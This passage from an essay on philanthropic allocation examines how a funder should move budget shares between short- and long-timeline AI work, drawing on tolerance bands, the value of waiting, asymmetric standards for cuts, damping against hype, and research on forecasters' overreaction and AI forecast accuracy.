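The "Smoothing and inertia" section of Open Philanthropy's 2018 update combines several of these rules without the arithmetic. The organisation would make a rough guess at the best allocation, base its budgets and staffing plans on it, and keep to them for a significant time, revisiting them only periodically. If the right budget for a cause turned out to differ from the current one, the organisation might make the change gradually over several years, especially if it was a cut.

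Part of the case for stable budgets was that the specialist who found a grant knew most of what Open Philanthropy knew about it, while other people knew about other causes. Comparing every grant with every alternative would have meant gathering all this knowledge each time. It was more practical to set a stable budget from an overall picture of a cause and let the specialist spend it. Stable budgets also helped specialists plan.

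Karnofsky, who wrote the update, also believed that philanthropy works best when a funder can draw on relationships and knowledge built up over years. Leaving a cause early would mean never finding out whether the work had succeeded, and might break implicit promises to grantees. So a cause that was doing well on practical grounds would often keep its funding even if another looked slightly better in the abstract, because switching would be disruptive for the funder and for others. This policy amounts to a tolerance band described in words. The organisation would still wind down areas for which it no longer saw any strong justification.

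A funder can calculate how much it loses by changing its shares gradually. Suppose the $100 million funder's credence has risen from 20% to 50%, and it raises the short-timeline share to 30% this year, 40% next year and 50% the year after. Compared with moving at once, it loses 0.11 in total, or about a tenth of one year's budget. The gradual move is worthwhile if it cuts the switching cost from 0.3 to below 0.19. If the funder instead takes five years, raising the share by six points a year, it loses 0.24, and the switching cost would have to fall below 0.06.

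The policy suited 2018 because Open Philanthropy then expected its giving to keep growing, perhaps for ten years or more, and a growing funder can shrink a share without cutting anyone's grant. A transition lasting several years was also short compared with the time most forecasters expected before transformative AI. If such AI may arrive within three years, the same transition could end after the date it was meant to prepare for.

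Periodic review can also fail to reach an answer, and the old share stays in force until it does. In *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019* (2019), Open Philanthropy repeated its earlier statement that it had a great deal of work left on how budgets for different focus areas should grow, and that it wasn't sure how much progress it would make.

### Waiting for better evidence

A funder whose expected gain only just exceeds the cost may still do better to wait. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) gives the example of a government considering a canal through Everglades National Park. If it waits, it can still build the canal later, but once it has built the canal, it can't restore the park. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by a clear margin. For some quite ordinary figures, an investor should wait until the benefits are twice the cost.

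They also considered projects whose value might suddenly drop to zero, for example because a rival brings out something better. This risk makes waiting less attractive. With an interest rate of 2% and a project whose value has no trend but fluctuates by about 14% a year, their formula implies that the investor should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the project becomes worthless, the threshold falls to about 1.3 times the cost. The arrival of transformative AI would likewise make an unused opportunity to prepare for it worthless. If the $100 million funder expects the gain to last five years, the credence at which it should move rises from 35% to 37% with a margin of 1.3, and to 41% with a margin of two.

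Waiting is worth much more when the funder knows that an answer is coming. Stokey (2016), in *Wait-and-see*, modelled firms facing a possible one-time change in tax policy. The firms stop investing until the question is settled, then carry out the projects they had shelved. Suppose a funder with a 20% share has reached a credence of 35%, and in three months an evaluator will publish a report that will, with equal probability, raise this to 50% or lower it to 20%. Moving the share to 35% now incurs a loss of 0.3 and leaves it wrong whatever the report finds, for a total loss of about 0.54 over five years. Waiting incurs a loss of 0.015 for the quarter, plus an even chance of losing 0.3 by moving afterwards, or about 0.17 in all, so the funder should wait.

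The case for waiting is weaker when no such report is due. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should be expected to reduce the uncertainty in its forecasts, it replied that on average it should, but that the uncertainty could easily grow. If timelines came to look shorter or stayed the same, the forecasters would probably be a little more confident. If timelines came to look longer, they might be less confident, because the probability would spread over more years. A funder that waits for more certainty might therefore learn a lot in a year and still not be ready to decide.

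The argument for waiting is weaker still for slow programmes. According to *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* (Maoz, 2008), uncertainty discourages investment in projects that are quick to build, but over some range it can encourage investment in projects that are slow enough. A firm that waits for good news before starting a five-year project will have nothing ready when the news comes. *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice* contains the stronger result that, if the delay is long enough and the investor doesn't discount the future, the best plan under uncertainty is the same as the best plan under certainty. Funding alignment organisations that need years to hire and train people is closer to this case than making emergency grants to existing groups, which a funder can do after the evidence arrives.

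*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds something similar in a model of an AI lab that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. If the lab gives safety research a constant share, choosing that share before anyone knows how well the safety technology works is nearly as good as choosing it afterward, unless the safety research also speeds up capabilities. The finding applies only loosely to foundations, because a lab can redirect its computers more easily than a foundation can redirect its grantees.

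But moving late also loses value. At a credence of 50% and a share of 20%, each year of delay loses 0.22, so a two-year delay, about as long as Open Philanthropy took to increase its AI giving after early 2023, loses more than switching does. A funder can reduce the risks of moving too early and too late by first hiring a grantmaker and looking for founders, which costs far less than moving $30 million. If this preparation cuts the time needed to start from a year to three months, a funder with three years left should move at a credence of about 40% instead of 44%.

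### Should cuts need more evidence than increases?

Even if raising and cutting a share cost the same, a funder with a small short-timeline share should want stronger evidence for cutting it. If the share is 20% and the funder would gain from a change for five years, evidence about twice as probable under short timelines as under long ones justifies an increase, while a cut requires evidence about three times as probable under long timelines as under short ones. If the gain would last only one year, no evidence justifies a cut. Even if the funder were certain that AI would come late, moving the whole short-timeline share would increase an $80 million long-timeline budget by only a quarter. That gain is worth 0.22, which is less than the cost of the change. The difference comes from the size of the share, so a funder that gives 80% to short-timeline work should want stronger evidence for raising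 it.

Cuts can also do more harm than increases. An organisation that receives less than it planned for may close, and its staff may leave the field for good, while one that receives more than it can use may spend some of it late. A funder with a growing budget can therefore apply a more lenient standard to increases than to cuts. A funder with a fixed budget can't, because giving one bucket more money means giving another less. If new money pays for the increase and the cost of switching is 0.1 instead of 0.3, the funder in the five-year example should act at a credence of about 28% instead of 35%.

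A funder can use reserves in place of budget growth for a while. The $100 million funder could raise annual short-timeline spending by $30 million at once and cut annual long-timeline spending by a further $10 million each year for three years. It would overspend by $20 million in the first year and $10 million in the second. Long-timeline grantees would get time to adjust, but the funder would have $30 million less to spend later.

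A funder that raises shares quickly and cuts them slowly needs to make sure it still cuts. The safest way to soften a cut is to change the timing of payments without changing the standard of evidence. The funder decides on a cut as soon as its credence leaves the band, tells the grantees that day, and then reduces their money over a period they can plan for. Short-timeline grants can also have a built-in end date. If a funder in 2026 pays for work that matters only before 2030, the agreement can end the grant at the end of 2029. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by then, the money becomes available without anyone having to argue for a cut.

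## Do fixed shares protect against overreacting to hype?

Every rule for moving money relies on someone's stated credence, and excitement about a new model may have distorted it. The simplest argument for fixed shares is that a funder can't overreact to news it ignores. The same argument supports damping, which means moving the budget only part of the way towards what the latest forecast implies. Fixed shares are the extreme case, in which the budget doesn't move at all.

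Funders have good reason to worry about overreacting to hype. The AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast date for automated coding at the end of 2025, then moved it earlier during 2026. A funder that followed every revision would have cut short-timeline work and then restored it, disrupting grantees both times. AI companies that need investors also benefit when people think transformative AI is near. Adjusting shares only partway loses little even when the forecast turns out to be right, because small gaps between a worldview's budget share and the funder's credence in it do little harm.

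However, a funder that uses fixed shares to respond less to bad evidence will also respond less to good evidence. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people overreact to evidence in general and whether they have done so with AI.

### How much should a credence move?

A funder that updates by Bayes' rule can't expect its credence to rise or fall on average. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in an essay after GPT-4's release, this means the chance of a credence growing x times can't exceed 1/x. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that one of their credences will later double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

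Suppose a funder has a 20% credence in short timelines but thinks there is a 60% chance that its credence will later reach 40%. Even if its credence fell to zero in every other case, its expected future credence would be 24%, above the 20% it holds now. The funder should therefore raise its credence today.

These limits leave room for large changes. A funder at 20% can consistently assign up to a 40% chance to reaching 50% one day, and up to a one-in-three chance to reaching 60%. But repeated large swings should be rare. If the funder's credence goes from 20% to 50%, back to 30% and then up to 60%, the limits on the three steps are 40%, 71% and 50%. Multiplying them shows that a sound updater would follow this path at most one time in seven.

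A predictable change in credence can still be legitimate. In Carlsmith's example, a person who is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election is about to open the newspaper. They should be 99% sure that their credence is about to rise. The 1% chance that it will drop to zero balances the 99% chance of a tiny increase.

In another of his examples, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign saying so at the one-mile mark. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. You should think it 80% likely that you will see no sign and raise your estimate of the chance of dying to 10%, although you still expect to survive.

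Timeline credences can be lopsided in the opposite way. A funder that gives a 20% chance to transformative AI by 2030 thinks there is an 80% chance that this credence will eventually reach zero. It should expect the credence to fall slightly as quiet months pass, with some chance of a sharp rise. Halving the small falls would matter little, but a rule that halves every change would also halve the sharp rise, which matters much more.

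Carlsmith was mainly concerned about people who react late. He imagined someone who is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a hypothetical future model, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model, and at 10% if GPT-6 disappointed them, so their estimate today should be 42%. But if they rely on gut feeling before seeing such a model, they may say 10% now and jump to 50% when it arrives. The mistake would be the earlier 10%, although an observer would probably think they had overreacted to a product launch. A funder that had fixed a share based on that 10% would be preserving the mistake.

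Carlsmith allows that a later reaction is sometimes less trustworthy than an earlier one. People with a phobia of flying know that they will think a crash much more likely once they are on the plane, but they shouldn't adopt that estimate in advance. They decide better on the ground, and this is the best analogy for a fixed share. On AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his future self more, because that person will have seen more. He thinks this should also apply if his future self is less afraid.

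### Do people overreact to evidence?

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) found a way to detect overreaction without knowing what the right beliefs were. They measure uncertainty about a yes-or-no question as p(1 − p), where p is the person's credence, and movement as the sum of the squared changes in p. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, movement must on average equal the uncertainty removed.

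Two coin tosses illustrate the rule. Before the first toss, the chance of two heads is 25%, so the uncertainty is 0.1875. If the first coin lands tails, the credence falls to zero, a movement of 0.0625. If it lands heads, the credence rises to 50%, then goes to 0 or 100% after the second toss, a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the initial uncertainty.

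A funder whose credence goes from 20% to 50%, 30% and 60% has a movement, or sum of squared changes, of 0.22. A sound updater who starts at 20% averages 0.16 over the whole period until the question is settled. The difference is mildly suspicious, but no single history can prove much. For a credence that starts at 50%, the lowest movement that Augenblick and Rabin could prove rules out sound updating with 95% confidence was 2.07, though their simulations suggested that the true threshold was about 1.3.

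They applied the test to 593,218 forecasts that 3,408 volunteers made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' beliefs moved 20% more than they should have, and 64% of the volunteers moved theirs too much. This tendency also persisted in individual forecasters. Among people who made an above-average number of forecasts, the correlation between excess movement in the first and second halves of a year was 0.71.

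Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came much closer to the benchmark. In more than 7 million transactions on sports events, they moved about 5% too much, and only about 1% too much after the researchers removed very small trades. A funder worried about excitable advisers may therefore do better relying on a pooled forecast than following one adviser halfway.

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) report that the average hides two opposite errors. They told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards at random. In the simplest version, one deck might have 60% diamonds and the other 40%. Participants saw one card and stated the chance that it came from each deck. The researchers varied the proportions to test 16 strengths of evidence.

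Participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. They went from overreacting to underreacting when a card was about 64% likely to point to the right deck, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were twice as strong as it was. When they could pay to see cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones.

The researchers fitted a curve to these responses, which can be applied to the $100 million funder. Suppose the funder has a 20% credence in short timelines. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 should raise that to 50%, but if the funder behaves like the average participant, it will move only to about 44%. Ten separate pieces of weak news, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, should together raise its credence from 20% to 39%, but if it exaggerates each one as participants did, it will reach 52%. The 52% figure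 may be too high, because people also underreacted to the number of cards when they saw several at once.

Markets showed the same pattern. Augenblick and colleagues studied over 5 million sports bets and the beliefs implied by over 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 share index. When an event was far off and the day's news revealed little about it, beliefs moved too much. In the last two weeks before an option expired, when news revealed a lot, they moved too little or about the right amount.

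If AI forecasts behave similarly, damping is more useful to a funder that thinks transformative AI is 25 years away than to one that thinks it is two years away. The funder with the longer timeline mostly sees weak evidence and will tend to overreact to it. The one with the shorter timeline should be seeing strong evidence and will tend to underreact, so halving its response would make that error worse.

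Some people argue for small updates by pointing to the record of good forecasters. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast 481 geopolitical questions in a four-year tournament. On a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst), people who made small, frequent changes scored 0.292, and people who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.432. Superforecasters, the best of the group, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time, while everyone else made two and changed them by 20 points.

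However, these people's first forecasts were better, so they had less to correct. The small changes themselves didn't make them accurate. Atanasov and colleagues tested this by recalculating every forecast as if the forecaster had made smaller or larger changes. Shrinking the changes made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Enlarging them by 20% to 30% improved scores by 0.3% on average, and 65% of people would have scored better with larger changes. The researchers warn against simply telling forecasters to take small steps.

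They also found that people who often re-entered their previous forecast tended to be less accurate, although the link was weak. A funder that confirms the same shares at every annual review is doing something similar.

The two tournament studies could both be right, although one found that beliefs moved too much and the other that people would have gained from moving further. Augenblick and Rabin counted every change along the way, while the recalculation scored only each person's last forecast, so people who exaggerate weak early news and play down strong late news would produce both results. It is also uncertain how far these findings apply to AI, since Atanasov and colleagues thought theirs might not hold in areas where large, sudden shifts are common, such as clinical drug trials.

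### Which error was more common on AI?

In October 2026 Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that most people had expected too little progress. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. A forecaster who assumed that whatever they promised within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd's forecasting record is a direct test of damping. In early 2025, when it was unclear whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the new trend, so his early forecasts were too slow.

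Other evaluations found a more mixed record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in its survey was almost exactly right on one benchmark and 20 points too low on another. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace they had predicted in their own scenario.

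| Forecast | Forecaster | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
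| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a software test, end of 2025 | Epoch AI's respondents | 88% | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | *AI 2027* | 85% | 74.5% |

The large errors in the table are all underestimates. The forecasts that were too high missed by 7 and 10.5 points, while Todd's FrontierMath forecast was already 62 points too low with months of the year left. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the misses have a common cause. Progress sped up in 2024 and stayed fast, so the misses are closer to one error than to a dozen. They also concern test scores and revenue, and nobody can yet score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would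 have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

The reversals of 2025 and 2026 are harder to interpret. In February 2026, a funder that had taken *AI 2027* as its forecast would have looked as if it had fallen for hype. *AI 2027* describes AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at the slower pace this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029, or between about mid-2028 and mid-2030 once they allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's estimate put the acceleration from AI five months ahead of the scenario. A funder that had cut short-timeline work in February to correct its earlier enthusiasm would have overreacted in the opposite direction. Damping would have protected it from that mistake too.

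Sceptics still have reasons to expect a bubble. They cite a survey in which 76% of AI researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They also note that a computer could play superb chess in the 1990s and nothing like AGI followed. The survey is weaker evidence than it once was, because the typical AI researcher also expected a mathematical result in the 2050s that came in 2026. Respondents who call something unlikely may still give it a 10% chance, which is enough to justify spending a good deal on it.

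A financial bubble would also be little evidence about timelines. Investors can overpay for a technology that works, and AI that only made office workers much more productive could still be worth a great deal. A crash would slow data centre construction and make longer timelines more likely, but it wouldn't prove that people with short timelines had been fooled.

### Three funders

The effect of damping depends on whether the credences are right. Suppose three funders each have $100 million a year, logarithmic returns and a 20% share for short-timeline work. All three put the probability of short timelines at 20% in the first year, then at 50%, 30% and 60% in the next three years. The figures are illustrative, but their rise, fall and second rise loosely follow the pattern of 2025 and 2026.

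The first funder keeps its share at 20%. The second matches its share to its credence every year, so it moves $30 million, then $20 million, then $30 million, or $80 million in total. The third moves its share halfway to the new credence each time. Its share goes to 35%, then 32.5%, then about 46%, and it moves about $31 million in total.

The table gives each funder's loss over the last three years, calculated with the formula for a stale share. The first column of losses applies if the stated credences were right, and the others apply if they were partly or wholly hype.

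| Funder | Money moved | Loss if the stated credences were right | Loss if the right credence was 35% in all three years | Loss if it stayed at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed 20% share | None | 0.633 | 0.183 | 0 |
| Moves halfway | $31 million | 0.087 | 0.027 | 0.243 |
| Tracks fully | $80 million | 0 | 0.178 | 0.553 |

If the credences were right, the halfway funder avoids about 86% of the fixed share's loss while moving less than half as much money as the funder that tracks fully. If the right credence was 35% throughout and the rest was noise, full tracking does only slightly better than the fixed share, and the halfway funder does far better than either. The fixed share does best only if the excitement gave no reason to change the credence.

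The table leaves out the cost of moving money. If every $10 million moved adds 0.1 to the loss and the credences are right, full tracking loses 0.80 in total, the fixed share 0.63 and the halfway rule 0.40. If each change instead adds 0.3 whatever its size, the fixed share beats both of the others. The best option is then to move once, to 50%, and stay there, which loses 0.40. Unlike the halfway rule, a tolerance band can produce that single move.

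How far a funder should move depends on how noisy its credences are. Suppose the old share was right, and the difference between it and the newly stated credence is partly a real change and partly random noise, each following a bell curve. The best policy is then to move this fraction of the way:

variance of real changes ÷ (variance of real changes + variance of noise)

Augenblick and Rabin calculated that random error could explain the excess movement in the tournament only if forecasts near 50% were typically off by 13 points, which they found implausible. Errors that large are more plausible for AI timelines, since Ajeya Cotra thought she would have given meaningfully different figures on another day. With 13 points of noise, a funder should move 57% of the way to a new forecast if real changes are typically 15 points, and 84% of the way if they are typically 30. If real changes are typically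 five points, it should move only 13% of the way, which is close to keeping a fixed share. Fixed shares therefore make most sense in quiet periods, when changes in forecasts are mostly noise.

### Does damping discount hype twice?

A careful funder's credence already allows for hype. Suppose the funder thinks it equally likely that 50% is the right figure and that the excitement is empty and 20% is still right. Its credence is then 35%, and the best share is also 35%. The halfway rule gives that share when applied to the raw figure of 50%. If the funder instead applies the rule to its credence of 35%, it ends up at 27.5% because it has discounted the same hype twice.

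The discount for hype also belongs in the likelihood ratio, where a funder can fit it to the source. For example, a funder might think a company is 80% likely to announce a breakthrough if timelines are short and 20% likely if they are long. If it then remembers that companies like to announce breakthroughs whatever happens, it might raise the second figure to 40%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 4 to 2, and the announcement would raise the funder's credence in short timelines from 20% to 33% instead of 50%. A finding from an evaluator with no stake in the result might deserve the full ratio of 4. A damping rule treats both sources the same, so the funder responds too weakly to the more trustworthy one.

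This mistake does little harm at modest credences. A funder at 27.5% that should be at 35% loses the equivalent of about 1.3% of its budget a year, compared with about 6% if it had stayed at 20%. The loss grows quickly when the evidence is strong. If a funder's credence rightly goes from 20% to 80% and it raises its share only to 50%, it loses the equivalent of about 18% of that year's budget, at a time when it thinks few years remain.

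The objection assumes that the funder's stated credence is its careful one. But staff talk every day to people who expect AI soon, AI companies gain from excitement, and some donors hold much of their wealth in AI shares. Someone under these pressures may sincerely state 50% and believe they have already corrected for hype, as Carlsmith's nervous flyer would about a plane in turbulence. The best reason to keep a mechanical rule is that it doesn't depend on people noticing their own bias.

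But pressure can also push forecasts the other way, as Cotra suspected when she revised hers. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility, many readers accused him of believing AI company leaders' hype, and he later concluded that he had underestimated progress. A forecaster who fears that accusation will already be lowering their estimates.

The halfway rule also protects only against hype that fades. If the right credence is 20% but everyone around the funder keeps saying 50%, the funder's share rises from 20% to 35%, then 42.5%, then about 46% after three years, which is most of the way to the wrong figure. To correct for a lasting bias, the funder would have to lower the credence itself.

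A fixed share protects a funder from hype only if the funder set it before the hype began, because otherwise it locks in the overreaction. Suppose a funder adopts a 60% share at the height of a boom when the right figure is 30%. Keeping that share loses 0.55 over three years, while moving halfway to 30% each year loses about 0.06.

A funder could test whether its forecasters overreact by asking them to forecast many questions that will be settled within a year, such as benchmark scores and company revenues, and to update their forecasts often. Their AI timelines would provide too little data. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their test only when total movement is at least 3, and a history like that of the three funders contributes 0.22, so the funder would need about 14 such histories. Because excess movement is a lasting trait, the results on short-term questions would indicate whose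 credences need damping. People might still behave differently when forecasting when AI will transform the world.
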